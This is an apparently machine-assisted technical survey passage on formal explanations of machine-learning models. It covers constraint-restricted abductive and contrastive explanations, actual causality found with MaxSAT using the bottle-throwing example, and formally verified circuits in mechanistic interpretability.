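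Some constraints do not cause this problem. One of Gorji and Rubin's case studies uses a decision tree built from the records of 6,945 patients with head injuries. The encoding replaces age with seven yes-or-no variables, one for each age group, and exactly one of them must be true. For a patient in the first group, the tree's path checks that she is not in the sixth or seventh. With the constraint, "in the first age group" can replace these two facts in the explanation, although the path never tests for the first group. This does not confuse correlation with causation, because the seven variables all describe one feature and no intervention could put the patient in two age groups at once.

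Their other case study is a tree that predicts whether player X has won a game of noughts and crosses. On one board, X fills the top row and O has the two bottom corners. The prediction has 8 explanations without constraints and 46 with the constraint that the players take turns. One of the 46 mentions no X, only that three particular squares are empty and that O has the bottom right corner. Gorji and Rubin confirm that X must have won such a game, since O could not have completed a line and the board is not full. This is a valid deduction about who won, but X won by filling the top row.

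### Rules mined from data

Yu and colleagues use MaxSAT to find the rules. Their method removes the class column from the training data and treats one value of one feature as the class to predict. It finds minimal if-then rules that predict this value without exception in the data, then repeats the process for the other values and features. In a set of census records, for example, it finds that every husband is married.

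They illustrate the effect with a short list of rules that predicts income from such records:

1. If the person is married, predict at least $50,000.
2. Otherwise, if the person is male and not a husband, predict less than $50,000.
3. Otherwise, predict at least $50,000.

For a separated man recorded as "not in family", the list predicts less than $50,000. Over all inputs, the only abductive explanation is {status, relationship, sex}. Yu and colleagues add the constraint that every man who is "not in family" is separated. The explanation then shrinks to {relationship, sex}, although the list checks status first. A married man who lives apart from his family would break the constraint, and the list would predict at least $50,000 for him.

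They say the constraint also leads to a larger contrastive explanation, {status, relationship}. That set is not minimal, because the constraint allows changing only the relationship to "husband", and that change alone changes the prediction. Their answer becomes correct if the analyst also adds the rule that every husband is married.

The experiments covered 24 datasets, some in several versions. The table is for four of the datasets and gives the average size of the smallest explanations for decision lists, the type of model in the income example.

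| Dataset | Abductive, without rules | Abductive, with rules | Contrastive, without rules | Contrastive, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult (income) | 7.46 | 3.65 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| compas (reoffending) | 5.65 | 3.74 | 1.01 | 1.15 |
| lending | 5.30 | 4.30 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| recidivism | 9.51 | 5.58 | 1.00 | 1.23 |

The strongest argument for using the rules is that an explanation with three or four features is much easier to read than one with seven or eight. Yu and colleagues also argue that contrastive explanations without rules rely on combinations that may never occur. But the average of 1.00 for the income data means that almost every decision had a but-for cause among the model's inputs. With the rules, many decisions no longer have a single feature whose change alters the output. The model is the same in both columns, and the rules only exclude the edits that would show the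 dependence.

The mined rules also exclude some real inputs. They averaged over 99% accuracy on records the method had not used, but there were about 2,116 rules per dataset. At these average figures, a new record would break about 19 rules on average, although a few unusual records might account for most of the violations. If the input being explained breaks a rule, its features contradict the hard constraints whatever the model does. For example, with the constraint x1 = x3 and the input (1,0,0), a solver could return {1,3} as an explanation for a model that reads only x2.

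Yu and colleagues used the rules to re-examine LIME, SHAP and Anchor, a method that looks for sufficient sets by sampling. They counted a method's answer as correct if it met the logical definition of an explanation. For decision lists, adding the rules raised the share of correct answers from 6% to 31% for LIME, from 49% to 92% for SHAP and from 24% to 74% for Anchor. They consider the higher figures more realistic. But with the rules, an answer that names x1 when the model reads x3 would also count as correct, so the higher figures are poor evidence that these methods find the features a model uses.

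Another part of their method is more helpful for causal claims. Given an explanation, it applies the deletion method to rules instead of features, testing them one at a time and discarding each rule that the guarantee does not need. An analyst can then ask whether an intervention could break each remaining rule. Rules that only describe the encoding, such as "exactly one age group", belong among the hard constraints in any case. If someone could break a rule, as with the two drugs, an explanation that needs that rule cannot support a claim about what would happen if they broke it.

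### Inputs that resemble the data

For images, nobody can write down rules that separate realistic inputs from unrealistic ones. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, instead add a second model, π, that outputs 1 for inputs it accepts as realistic. The condition for a sufficient set becomes:

for every input x: if xi = vi for all i in S and π(x) = 1, then κ(x) = c.

Their example is a decision tree that distinguishes images of the digit 0 from images of the digit 1. Suppose some set of pixels guarantees the answer "0" for every image of a digit. Filling the remaining pixels with part of a cat picture might make the tree answer "1", so the set is not sufficient without π. A user who only wants to know how the tree treats digits has little use for the extra pixels needed to exclude cats.

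Restricting the domain in this way can make explanations much harder to compute. Finding a subset-minimal explanation for a decision tree takes polynomial time, but Amir and colleagues prove that the task becomes NP-hard when the detector is a more expressive model, such as a neural network. In general, explaining a model together with a detector is at least as hard as explaining the detector. Assuming P and NP differ, Amir and colleagues also prove that neural networks and decision trees can combine a classifier and a detector of their own type in a single model, but linear classifiers cannot.

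The detector also makes the explanation depend on two models, and a feature can enter the minimal set because of either one. If the detector accepts only inputs with x1 = x3, a feature that the original model does not read can enter the set, as in the earlier example. A more accurate detector does not solve this problem. Finding out which of two correlated features a model uses requires considering inputs where they differ, and an accurate detector rejects those inputs if they never occur in the data.

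### Finite samples

Sample-based explanations treat a list of inputs and their outputs, such as the training data, as the whole domain. Marques-Silva credits Martin Cooper and Leila Amgoud with showing in 2023 that abductive explanations can be rigorously defined this way. The approach works without access to the model's formulas, so it is an option for models too complex to encode. Marques-Silva adds that it has drawbacks.

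One drawback is that a set counts as sufficient if the sample happens to contain no counterexample. Sufficiency then means that every sampled input with these values has the output c, which is a correlation in the sample even if a solver proves it.

Six census records listed by Yu and colleagues, including the separated man's, show how weak the guarantee can be. The income list predicts less than $50,000 for two of the six people and at least $50,000 for the others. Over these records, the separated man's prediction has five abductive explanations: {education}, {status}, {occupation}, {relationship} and {sex, hours worked}. The list does not use education, occupation or hours. Education is an explanation only because both people with the lower prediction left school early, and occupation only because nobody else in the sample works in services. One more record, of a married service worker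 who left school early, would refute both explanations. Larger samples rule out more of these coincidences, but they cannot distinguish between two features that always vary together.

### Snow behind a wolf

Imagine a model trained to distinguish wolves from huskies. All the wolves in its training photographs stand in snow and none of the huskies do, and the model learns to output "wolf" if there is snow and "husky" if there is not. We can describe each photograph by two features: whether there is snow and whether the animal has a wolf's build.

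For a photograph of a wolf in snow, the only explanation of either kind over all four combinations is {snow}. Snow is a cause of the output, since removing it from the image changes the answer to "husky". But snow does not cause an animal to be a wolf, and painting it behind a husky changes only the model's answer. Species and background are correlated in the data because of where the photographers found the animals. The animal's species is not a cause of the output when the background stays the same, since replacing the wolf with a husky in the same snow still gives "wolf".

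Now suppose an analyst allows only inputs that resemble the training photographs, where snow and a wolf's build always occur together. The set {wolf's build} becomes an abductive explanation too, and the solver may return it instead of {snow}. The guarantee holds for all such photographs, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the model recognises wolves by their build. A model that did so would have the same explanations over this domain.

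The restriction therefore hides the fault that an unrestricted explanation would reveal. A photograph of a husky in snow is possible but missing from the data. The method that finds the rule "every husband is married" would also find "every animal in snow is a wolf". Used as a hard constraint, the second rule would exclude the husky photograph, which the model gets wrong.

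## Cases in which the model's intermediate steps decide the cause

Abductive and contrastive explanations depend only on the function a model computes, so the three devices with the same truth table had the same explanations at every input. Actual causes can also depend on the model's intermediate steps. The earlier proof that actual causes coincide with contrastive explanations assumed a structural model with no variables between the features and the output. Adding such variables can change which features are causes.

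### Suzy and Billy

In a standard example of causal preemption, Suzy and Billy each throw a stone at a bottle. Suzy's stone arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had stood. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's stone would have shattered the bottle. Most people say that Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter and Billy's did not.

Let ST and BT be 1 if Suzy and Billy throw, and let BS be 1 if the bottle shatters. From throws to outcome, the function is BS = ST or BT. When both throw, either throw guarantees a broken bottle, so {ST} and {BT} are both abductive explanations, and the only contrastive explanation is {ST, BT}. These sets treat Suzy and Billy alike. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, point out that a structural model with only these three variables cannot distinguish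 Suzy's stone hitting first from both stones hitting at once. The usual remedy is to add the variables SH (Suzy's stone hits the bottle) and BH (Billy's stone hits it):

SH = ST

BH = BT and not SH

BS = SH or BH

The actual values are ST = 1, BT = 1, SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1. Substituting the first two equations into the third gives BS = ST or BT again, so the table and the explanations do not change.

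The modified Halpern–Pearl definition requires that changing a candidate cause would prevent the outcome while some set W of other variables keeps its actual values.

| Candidate | Change | Variables held | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST = 1 | ST = 0 | none | SH = 0, BH = 1, BS = 1 |
| ST = 1 | ST = 0 | BH = 0 | SH = 0, BH = 0, BS = 0 |
| BT = 1 | BT = 0 | any of ST, SH and BH, or none | SH = 1, BH = 0, BS = 1 |
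| ST = 1 and BT = 1 | both 0 | none | SH = 0, BH = 0, BS = 0 |

The second row shows that Suzy's throw is an actual cause. Billy's is not, because Suzy's stone hits the bottle whether or not he throws. The outcome would depend on his throw only if ST or SH were set to 0, but both are actually 1. The two throws together pass the change test but fail the minimality condition, since Suzy's throw passes alone. The contrastive explanation {ST, BT} is therefore not an actual cause in this model. BT is not part of any actual cause, although {BT} is an abductive explanation.

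The older versions of the definition let W take values that did not occur, such as Suzy not throwing. The outcome would then depend on Billy's throw, so these versions need another condition to exclude him. It requires his throw to shatter the bottle when Suzy does not throw, even if BH is held at its actual value of 0, and it would not. Halpern removed this condition by allowing W to take only its actual values. His reason was that people who blame Suzy and not Billy point to what happened: her stone hit and his did not.

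A trained model can have the same structure. Suppose a rule list approves a loan if the applicant has a high income, and otherwise approves it if the applicant has collateral. For an applicant with both, the first rule blocks the second, as Suzy's stone blocks Billy's, so the high income is the actual cause of the approval. If another model checks collateral first, the collateral is the cause. If a third model computes "income or collateral" in a single step, only the two facts together are a cause. All three models approve the same applicants, and a solver would return the same minimal sets for all three.

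### When intermediate steps make a difference

Part of the earlier result still applies in these cases. Changing the features in a contrastive explanation alters the output without holding any other variables fixed, so the set either is an actual cause or contains a smaller one. Halpern proves that a but-for cause is a cause under all three versions of his definition. A contrastive explanation with a single feature is therefore a cause whatever the model's intermediate steps are.

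Larger contrastive explanations can fail to be causes only if some input affects the output in opposite directions along different paths. Suzy's throw helps to shatter the bottle by hitting it, but it also protects the bottle by blocking Billy's stone. Holding BH (whether Billy's stone hits) at 0 removes the protective effect. If each input affects the output in the same direction along all its paths, holding an intermediate variable fixed reveals no new causes, because it can only block effects that help to change the output.

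Both ways of computing the three-feature classifier meet this condition, because they use only "and" and "or". The small ReLU network from earlier also meets it, because raising x1 or x3 raises n1 and lowers n2, both of which favour class 1, and raising x2 only raises n2. In all three cases, the contrastive explanations are still exactly the actual causes among the features when the structural model includes the intermediate steps.

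Holding intermediate variables at their actual values can also make a feature a cause when no explanation contains it. Suppose a network has two neurons, n1 = ReLU(x) and n2 = ReLU(x), and predicts class 2 if n2 is greater than n1 and class 1 otherwise. The neurons are always equal, so the network always predicts class 1 and the empty set is the only abductive explanation. But at x = 1, setting x to 0 while holding n2 at 1 gives class 2, so x = 1 is an actual cause of the prediction, even though no input produces n1 = 0 and n2 = 1 together.

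Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, give a reason for holding variables fixed that also supports calling x a cause of an output that never varies with it. In their example, a person's gender affects a loan decision through salary and through how reliable the lender thinks the person is. Someone may accept the first influence and object to the second, and holding one variable fixed isolates the effect of the other. If the two effects cancelled out, the decision would not vary with gender, and no explanation over the inputs would show that the lender's view of reliability depended on gender.

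### Finding actual causes with MaxSAT

*From Checking to Inference* (Ibrahim and Pretschner, 2020) uses MaxSAT to find actual causes in models with yes-or-no variables and no loops. The user names a candidate cause, such as "Suzy threw and Billy threw", and the solver looks for the smallest part of it that is a cause by itself.

| Constraint | Purpose | Type |
|---|---|---|
| BS = 0 | the outcome does not occur | hard |
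| background conditions lead both to throw | context | hard |
| BS ↔ (SH or BH) | equation for the outcome | hard |
| (SH ↔ ST) or SH = 1 | SH follows its equation or keeps its actual value | hard |
| (BH ↔ (BT and not SH)) or BH = 0 | BH follows its equation or keeps its actual value | hard |
| not both ST = 1 and BT = 1 | at least one candidate changes | hard |
| ST = 1 | Suzy's throw keeps its actual value | soft, weight 1 |
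| BT = 1 | Billy's throw keeps its actual value | soft, weight 1 |

The encoding omits the equations that link ST and BT to the background conditions, so the solver can change either throw as an outside intervention would. The "or" in the constraints for SH and BH lets the solver choose which variables to hold fixed without trying every possible set W. This technique comes from *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving* (Ibrahim, Rehwald and Pretschner, 2019).

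BS = 0 forces both SH and BH to be 0. The actual value of SH is 1, so SH must follow its equation, which requires ST = 0. BH is already 0 in the actual scenario, so the solver can hold it there and leave BT at 1. The optimal solution therefore violates only one constraint, ST = 1, and Suzy's throw is the cause.

If SH and BH had to follow their equations, BH = 0 would also require BT = 0. The solver would then return the two-element set {ST, BT}, which is the contrastive explanation. Both problems have the same soft constraints, and the solver returns a minimal correction subset (MCS) in each, but the MCS is an actual cause only when the constraints allow variables to be held fixed.

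The permission also changes the minimal unsatisfiable subsets (MUSes). ST = 1 by itself still contradicts the hard constraints, but BT = 1 does not, so {ST} is the only MUS. An MUS now guarantees the outcome even if someone holds other variables at their actual values. Billy's throw does not guarantee it, because the bottle survives if Suzy does not throw and BH stays at 0. An analyst who wants a sufficient set that accounts for the model's intermediate steps could therefore extract an MUS from these constraints with the methods described earlier.

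Ibrahim and Pretschner compare actual causes with the minimal cut sets that safety engineers compute from fault trees, diagrams of how component failures combine into an accident. A minimal cut set is a minimal set of events that together produce the accident. They call it only a sufficient cause, because computing it doesn't test whether the accident would have happened without those events. Abductive explanations have the same limitation.

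A single MaxSAT call returns one smallest cause within the candidate, even if there are others, and doesn't identify the fewest variables that must be held fixed. Ibrahim and Pretschner list every variable that has its actual value in the solution, which here includes both BH and BT, although only BH matters. Özcan, Alrajeh and Craven, in *Reasoning About Actual Causality in Answer Set Programming* (2025), object that readers can't see from such a list why the causal claim holds. Checking each variable by hand is impractical in large models, and one of their test queries has a minimal set W of more than 600 variables. Their own tool uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming designed for hard search problems, to list all the causes, each with a minimal W.

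### Speed and complexity

Ibrahim and Pretschner tested their method on 37 models, including a 95-variable model of a 2002 mid-air collision and several models of how employees could steal a company's master encryption key. The largest model was artificial and had 8,207 variables. They compared MaxSAT with integer linear programming and with the 2019 method, which lists every solution of a Boolean formula. On 224 queries about the larger models, the 2019 method answered 187 before running out of memory or reaching the two-hour limit. MaxSAT and integer linear programming answered all 224, taking at most about 100 seconds per query.

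MaxSAT was usually faster than integer programming. For one model with 4,103 variables, finding causes inside candidates of up to 50 events took about 2 seconds with MaxSAT and 5 with integer programming. For the encryption-key model with 7,150 variables, MaxSAT took 71 seconds and integer programming took 98.

Another integer program finds a cause without being given a candidate. It first minimises the total number of variables changed or held fixed, which gives the cause with the highest degree of responsibility, and then minimises the number changed. It solved 63 of 67 queries on large models. It took 63 seconds on the model with 8,207 variables but ran out of memory on the encryption-key model with 7,150, so the form of the equations evidently matters as well as their number. Özcan and colleagues later found that the program can miss every cause of some compound outcomes because it wrongly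 excludes variables mentioned in the outcome from causes. None of the benchmark queries involved such an outcome.

Özcan and colleagues reran the benchmarks with 500 queries that supplied a candidate. Their tool answered each query in under 10 seconds with less than 1 GB of memory, while MaxSAT needed up to 25 seconds and 10 GB and left one query unanswered. So MaxSAT can handle models of this size, but it is no longer the fastest method, and it does an easier task.

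In *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026) describe an algorithm that lists all actual causes and works for variables with more than two values. They tested it on models with up to 15 variables. Özcan and colleagues had already given a proof, for yes-or-no variables, that a method finds all the causes and nothing else, although Woydt, Kersting and colleagues say that no earlier method had such a proof.

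How hard it is to check a candidate depends on the version of the definition. In the table, D₁ᵖ is the class of problems whose answer is "yes" exactly when an NP question and a coNP question both have the answer "yes". D₂ᵖ is the corresponding class one level higher. "Complete" means a problem is among the hardest in its class.

| Version | Any candidate | Single event |
|---|---|---|
| original (2001), yes-or-no variables | NP-complete | NP-complete |
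| original (2001), any variables | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| updated (2005) | D₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| modified (2015) | D₁ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |

Checking a cause under the modified version involves two questions. The NP question is whether changing the candidate while holding some variables fixed can prevent the outcome. The coNP question is whether every smaller candidate fails, and for a single event the only smaller candidate is the empty set. Checking a contrastive explanation involves the same two questions with no variables held fixed, so holding variables fixed does not move the problem into a harder complexity class.

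### Defining causes without interventions

The definition and the encoding both rely on interventions. *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning Based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines causation without them, which might make a purely logical explanation seem closer to a causal one. The paper describes a possible world by its facts and a set of rules, such as "Suzy's stone hits if and only if she throws". One world is at least as close to the actual world as another if it keeps every actual rule and every actual fact that the other keeps.

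They prove that, in models without loops, some facts are an actual cause in the modified Halpern–Pearl sense if and only if three conditions hold:

- The facts and the outcome are both actual.
- If all the facts were false and the background conditions the same, the outcome might not occur.
- If only some of the facts could differ, the outcome would still occur.

"Might" means in at least one of the closest worlds, and "would" means in all of them.

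Suppose Suzy decided to throw but did not. In one of the closest worlds, all the later rules still hold, so Billy's stone hits and the bottle shatters. Another breaks the rule for BH as well and keeps the fact that Billy's stone does not hit, so the bottle stays intact. The first world keeps more rules, but the second keeps a fact that the first changes, so neither is closer than the other. The bottle therefore might not have shattered, and Suzy's throw is a cause. Now suppose Billy decided to throw but did not. The world in which only that differs keeps every other rule and fact, so it is closer than any world with an intact bottle, and the bottle would still have shattered. In Suzy's case, the second world has the same effect as holding BH at 0.

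This approach needs no interventions, but it still needs the rules, and how they are written can affect which events count as causes. Replacing BS ↔ (SH or BH) with BS ↔ (ST or BT), while leaving the rules for SH and BH unchanged, gives a set of constraints with exactly the same solutions. But holding BH at 0 no longer saves the bottle when Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw is no longer a cause by itself, and only the two throws together are. Abductive and contrastive explanations depend only on the solutions, so they are the same for both sets of constraints. A solver also treats "SH ↔ ST" and "ST ↔ SH" as equivalent, although one is a rule for SH and the other a rule for ST. The MaxSAT encoding restores the direction by adding "or SH = 1" to the constraint.

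Halpern and Pass generalise the definition to any theory that determines what would be true if something else were. In their version, A is a cause of B if both are true and there is a true statement C such that, if A were false and C true, B would be false. A must also be minimal. If C can only be a list of facts joined by "and", their version agrees with the modified definition in structural models.

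Under other choices, Billy's throw counts as a cause. If C may contain "or", it can be "Suzy's stone misses or Billy's stone misses", which is true because Billy's missed. In one treatment of counterfactuals that Halpern and Pass consider, this C permits a case in which Billy does not throw and both stones miss, so his throw becomes a cause. His throw can also be a cause under a theory that allows backtracking, in which changing an event can change what led to it. If neither child throws in the closest world without Billy's throw, the bottle does not shatter there. An input domain that makes two correlated features change together has a similar effect.

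Another of their examples raises a problem for contrastive explanations. Bob runs out of a room with a ticking bomb, which he could have defused by entering a secret 100-digit code. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, running away is a cause of the explosion because entering the right code would have prevented it, even if Bob had no chance of guessing the code. A contrastive explanation likewise needs only one set of new values that changes the output, however unlikely those values are. Under Halpern and Pass's version, with C restricted to facts joined by "and", the answer depends instead on what Bob would have done in the closest world where he stayed.

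Neither paper shows that a contradiction between constraints is enough to establish a cause. Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues add rules that belong to particular variables, and Halpern and Pass rely on a theory of counterfactuals and a choice of permitted conditions. The model's function determines what would happen if its inputs were edited, but in cases of preemption the analyst has to supply this kind of further information.

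### Trained networks as structural models

MaxSAT can therefore find actual causes, but only relative to a structural model that someone supplies. Accident investigators have to construct that model and may disagree about it, whereas a trained network's computation graph already is one. Each neuron's value is given by an equation in terms of earlier neurons, a feed-forward network has no loops, and anyone with access to the network can hold a neuron at a chosen value and compute the rest.

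The MaxSAT encoding covers only yes-or-no variables, so it must be changed to handle real-valued neurons. In Max-SMT, the corresponding constraint would be "the neuron's value follows its equation or equals its actual value". None of the benchmark models was a neural network, so the reported times don't show how well this would scale. Trained networks generally contain both positive and negative weights, so an input can raise the output along one path and lower it along another. Analysts therefore cannot assume that contrastive explanations are still actual causes once neurons are variables.

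The larger difficulty is interpreting the intermediate steps. The verdict on Suzy and Billy is convincing because BH = 0 means that Billy's stone did not hit the bottle, and it is clear why that fact should stay fixed. An analysis of a network might find that a feature caused the output when a certain neuron is held at 0.37. This can be correct for the computation graph, but if the neuron corresponds to nothing a person recognises, nobody can judge whether it makes sense to hold it there. The analyst could instead treat a whole layer or group of neurons as one variable, but as in the bottle example, a different choice of variables can give a different cause.

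## Minimal sets of internal components

In the earlier examples, the soft constraints were a network's equations or activation values. An analyst can also use soft constraints that each require a component, such as a neuron, to stay in the network. Analysts can use these three kinds of constraint to answer different questions.

| Soft constraint | Effect of dropping it | What a minimal set contains |
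|---|---|---|
| the component follows its equation | it can take any value | computations that guarantee the output |
| the component has its actual value | it follows its equation but its value can differ | intermediate results that guarantee the output |
| the component stays in the network | it takes a replacement value | components that reproduce the output without the rest |

### Soft equations

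Programmers can use soft equations to find bugs. Jose and Majumdar (2010), in *Cause Clue Clauses*, start from a program, an input on which it fails and an assertion that it should have satisfied. They make the input and the assertion hard and the program's statements soft. One of their examples reads from an array with positions 0, 1 and 2. If the index is 1, the program adds 2 and tries to read position 3:

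index1 = 1 (input, hard)

index2 = index1 + 2 (soft)

i = index2 (soft)

i < 3 (assertion, hard)

The two soft statements together are the only MUS. A MaxSAT solver instead returns a correction, which here is the addition, and the programmer can repair the program by adding 1 rather than 2. To find other candidates, the tool adds a hard constraint that excludes this answer and calls the solver again. It then finds the earlier "if" statement that sends index 1 to the faulty line. Dropping i = index2 would also remove the contradiction above, although Jose and Majumdar do not list it.

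Jose and Majumdar tested the tool on faulty versions of a 173-line program for avoiding aircraft collisions. In 1,367 of 1,440 runs, the reported lines included the one that a person would identify as the bug. The programmer had to check about 8% of the code on average, so the tool usually reported correct lines as well. In one version, someone had replaced the constant 100 with 300, and the tool reported eight lines, including the one that returns the program's answer. Changing that line would satisfy the assertion, but they reject this as a repair.

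For a trained network, the false claim about the output replaces the assertion. Dropping a neuron's equation lets the solver choose that neuron's value while the other neurons still follow their equations, which is how an intervention works. An MCS is therefore a minimal set of neurons whose values someone could overwrite to change this output. Finding actual causes also requires being able to hold other neurons at their actual values, as in the bottle example.

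Overwriting the output neuron always changes the output, just as changing the returned answer always satisfies the assertion. The corrections are therefore informative only if the analyst keeps the output's equation hard.

### Soft activation values

Values near the output cause a similar problem. The small ReLU network from earlier has hidden neurons n1 = ReLU(2x1 + x3) and n2 = ReLU(−x1 + x2 − x3), and scores s1 = n1 − 4n2 for class 1 and s2 = −n1 + 4n2 for class 2. At (1,1,3), n1 is 5, n2 is 0 and the scores are 5 and −5. Suppose the equations are hard and the values of the features, hidden neurons and scores are all soft. The minimal sets that guarantee class 1 then include these:

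| Minimal set | Why it guarantees class 1 |
|---|---|
| s1 = 5 | s2 must be −5 |
| n2 = 0 | class 2 would need a negative n1 |
| x1 = 1 and x3 = 3 | n2 must be 0 |
| x1 = 1 and n1 = 5 | x3 must be 3, so n2 must be 0 |

The values in the last layer guarantee the prediction in every network, because the prediction is the class with the highest score. If these values are among the soft constraints, the solver can return them and the analyst learns nothing. Analysts usually avoid this by making only the values in one earlier layer soft.

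This also excludes sets like the one in the last row, which is misleading for another reason. The solver infers x3 = 3 from n1 = 5, but overwriting n1 with 5 does not change x3. If n1 is overwritten with 5 on the input (1,4,0), n2 is 3 and the network predicts class 2.

Inferring back from a neuron to the features can mislead even within one layer. In the earlier network with n1 = ReLU(x) and n2 = ReLU(x), the output is class 2 only if n2 is greater than n1. If the equations for both neurons are hard constraints, the neurons are always equal, so the empty set guarantees class 1. If the analyst drops these equations and requires only that the neurons not be negative, the minimal set at x = 1 is n1 = 1 and n2 = 1, since overwriting either neuron can change the class. The hard equations have the same effect as a rule that two correlated features must agree. A claim about interventions on a layer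 therefore requires dropping the equations that lead up to that layer.

Activation patterns are less specific than exact values because they record only whether each ReLU neuron is active (above 0) or inactive. At (1,1,3), n1 is active and n2 is inactive. The inactive state of n2 is enough to guarantee class 1, so it is a minimal activation pattern. This pattern covers every input for which x2 is at most x1 + x3, including inputs far from the original. Chuqin Geng and colleagues have worked on finding minimal patterns by removing neuron states that the guarantee does not need.

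If two sets of constraints A and B contradict each other, a Craig interpolant is a formula that follows from A, contradicts B and mentions only variables that appear in both. Kolárik and colleagues let A describe the input and B contain the network and the negated prediction, so the interpolant is a condition on the features. This condition can combine several features. For the same network, one such condition that guarantees class 1 is x1 + x3 ≥ 4, which no set of fixed feature values could express.

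An analyst could get a condition on neurons by putting the input and the first layer's equations in A and everything later in B. At (1,1,3), one possible interpolant is n1 ≥ 4n2, but this only restates the last layer's rule for choosing between the classes. Another is n2 ≤ 0, if B also includes n1 ≥ 0. Different interpolation algorithms return stronger or weaker formulas, and the neurons in the resulting formula need not form a minimal set.

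### Circuits with guarantees

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that reproduces some behaviour when the other components are overwritten, or "patched". The replacement values may be zeros, averages over many inputs, or the network's activations on a different input. The analyst chooses what to treat as a component, such as a neuron, an attention head or a convolutional filter.

Researchers usually test a circuit on a finite list of inputs, so it may fail on an input that is almost identical. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use network verifiers to prove that a circuit works over a continuous range. Let G be the full network, C a circuit and Z a set of inputs, such as all images within a small distance of some originals. A circuit is input-robust if, for fixed replacement values,

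for every input z in Z: the outputs of C and G on z differ by at most δ.

It is patching-robust if it tolerates a range of replacement values. For each chosen input x, the condition is

for every z in Z: if the removed components have their activations on z, the outputs of C and G on x differ by at most δ.

Verifiers normally take a single network, so Hadad and colleagues combine two copies of the network into one. To check input-robustness, they feed the same input to the full network and to a copy in which the removed components have fixed values. The verifier then searches for an input that makes the two outputs differ by more than δ. To check patching-robustness, they feed z to the full network and x to the copy, and give the removed components in the copy the activations they have in the full network. Checking both properties at once takes three copies.

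### Several minimal circuits in one network

Because a circuit with fewer components is easier to interpret, Hadad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of minimality for faithful circuits, meaning circuits that pass whatever test the analyst has chosen:

- Quasi-minimal: removing at least one of the components makes the circuit unfaithful.
- Locally minimal: removing any single component makes it unfaithful.
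- Subset-minimal: no smaller circuit inside it is faithful.
- Cardinally minimal: no faithful circuit anywhere in the network has fewer components.

They illustrate these with a network of six components and two inputs, each 0 or 1. The symbol ⊕ means exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one of its two arguments is 1.

v1 = x2

v2 = v3 = x1

v4 = v5 = x1 ⊕ x2

v6 = x2 ⊕ x2 = 0

The output is v1 ⊕ v2 ⊕ v3 ⊕ v4 ⊕ v5 ⊕ v6. The equal pairs cancel, so the network outputs x2. A circuit is faithful here if it also outputs x2 on all four inputs when the removed components are set to 0.

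| Circuit | Output | Strictest kind of minimality |
|---|---|---|
| {v1} | x2 | cardinal |
| {v2, v4} | x1 ⊕ (x1 ⊕ x2) = x2 | subset |
| {v1, v2, v3} | x2 ⊕ x1 ⊕ x1 = x2 | local |
| {v1, v6} | x2 ⊕ 0 = x2 | quasi |
| {v1, v2} | x2 ⊕ x1 | not faithful |

Hadad and colleagues give {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5} as their example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal. But removing any one of its components changes its output, so it is also locally minimal.

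Sixteen of the 64 possible circuits are faithful, and five of those are subset-minimal: {v1} and the four pairs that combine v2 or v3 with v4 or v5. {v1} suggests that the network copies x2, while {v2, v4}, which has no component in common with {v1}, suggests that the network computes x1 ⊕ x2 and then cancels x1. Both circuits reproduce the output exactly, so this test cannot show that either is *the* mechanism.

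Neither circuit includes every component that affects the output. In the full network, flipping the value of any one component flips the output, even for v6, which is otherwise always 0. All six components therefore pass the but-for test on every input, but the smallest circuit contains only one of them.

### When adding components preserves faithfulness

For features, the deletion method always returned a subset-minimal set because adding features to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient. Circuits can lack this monotonicity. In the six-component network, {v1} is faithful, but {v1, v2} is not. Deletion can remove v6, but removing any other component from the full network changes the output, so the method returns {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5} whatever the order of deletion and never finds {v1}.

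Freeing a feature only drops a constraint, so every existing counterexample remains. Patching a neuron with 0 replaces its equation with the constraint that its value is 0, which can exclude existing counterexamples. Circuits under a fixed patch are therefore not necessarily MUSes, although the search for them looks much the same.

Hadad and colleagues prove that faithfulness is monotone under three conditions:

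1. A faithful circuit must be both input-robust and patching-robust, with any of the allowed patches on any of the allowed inputs.
2. The inputs that supply the patches include all the inputs on which the circuit must work.
3. The possible activations are closed under concatenation. This means that if some components can have certain values on one input, and other components can have certain values on another, then some input gives all of these values together.

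The six-component network shows why the third condition matters. Suppose the removed components all take their values from any one other input. {v1} is still faithful, because the removed pairs cancel. {v1, v2} still fails, because v2 comes from the original input and v3 from the other one, so they may differ and no longer cancel. The network violates closure because some inputs give v2 = 1 and some give v3 = 0, but no input gives both.

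If each removed component can instead take either of its values independently of the others, faithfulness becomes monotone. The only subset-minimal circuit is then {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5}. Removing a component now means dropping its equation, so this circuit is an MUS of soft equations. It is larger than {v1}, but it includes every component whose normal variation could affect the output.

Closure is hard to satisfy in ordinary networks. The values in one layer determine those in the next, so combining the early activations from one input with the later activations from another usually gives a state that no input produces. If the components include a whole layer and any later neuron whose value varies, closure fails. The fully connected network in the experiments below has this structure, so the theorem does not establish that its circuits are subset-minimal. The robustness guarantees still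 hold because the verifier checks each circuit directly.

### Blocking sets

A blocking set contains at least one component of every faithful circuit. In the six-component network with zero-patching, the minimal blocking sets are {v1, v2, v3} and {v1, v4, v5}. Their minimal hitting sets are the five subset-minimal circuits. This is the hitting-set duality described earlier, with circuits in place of abductive explanations and blocking sets in place of contrastive ones.

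When faithfulness is monotone, a set is blocking if and only if the full network becomes unfaithful without it. Hadad and colleagues use this to search for the smallest faithful circuit. Their algorithm tests all single components, then pairs, then larger sets up to a chosen size. After each size, the MaxSAT solver RC2 computes a smallest hitting set of the blocking sets found so far. If the verifier confirms that this hitting set is faithful, no smaller faithful circuit exists. Otherwise, its size is still a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit.

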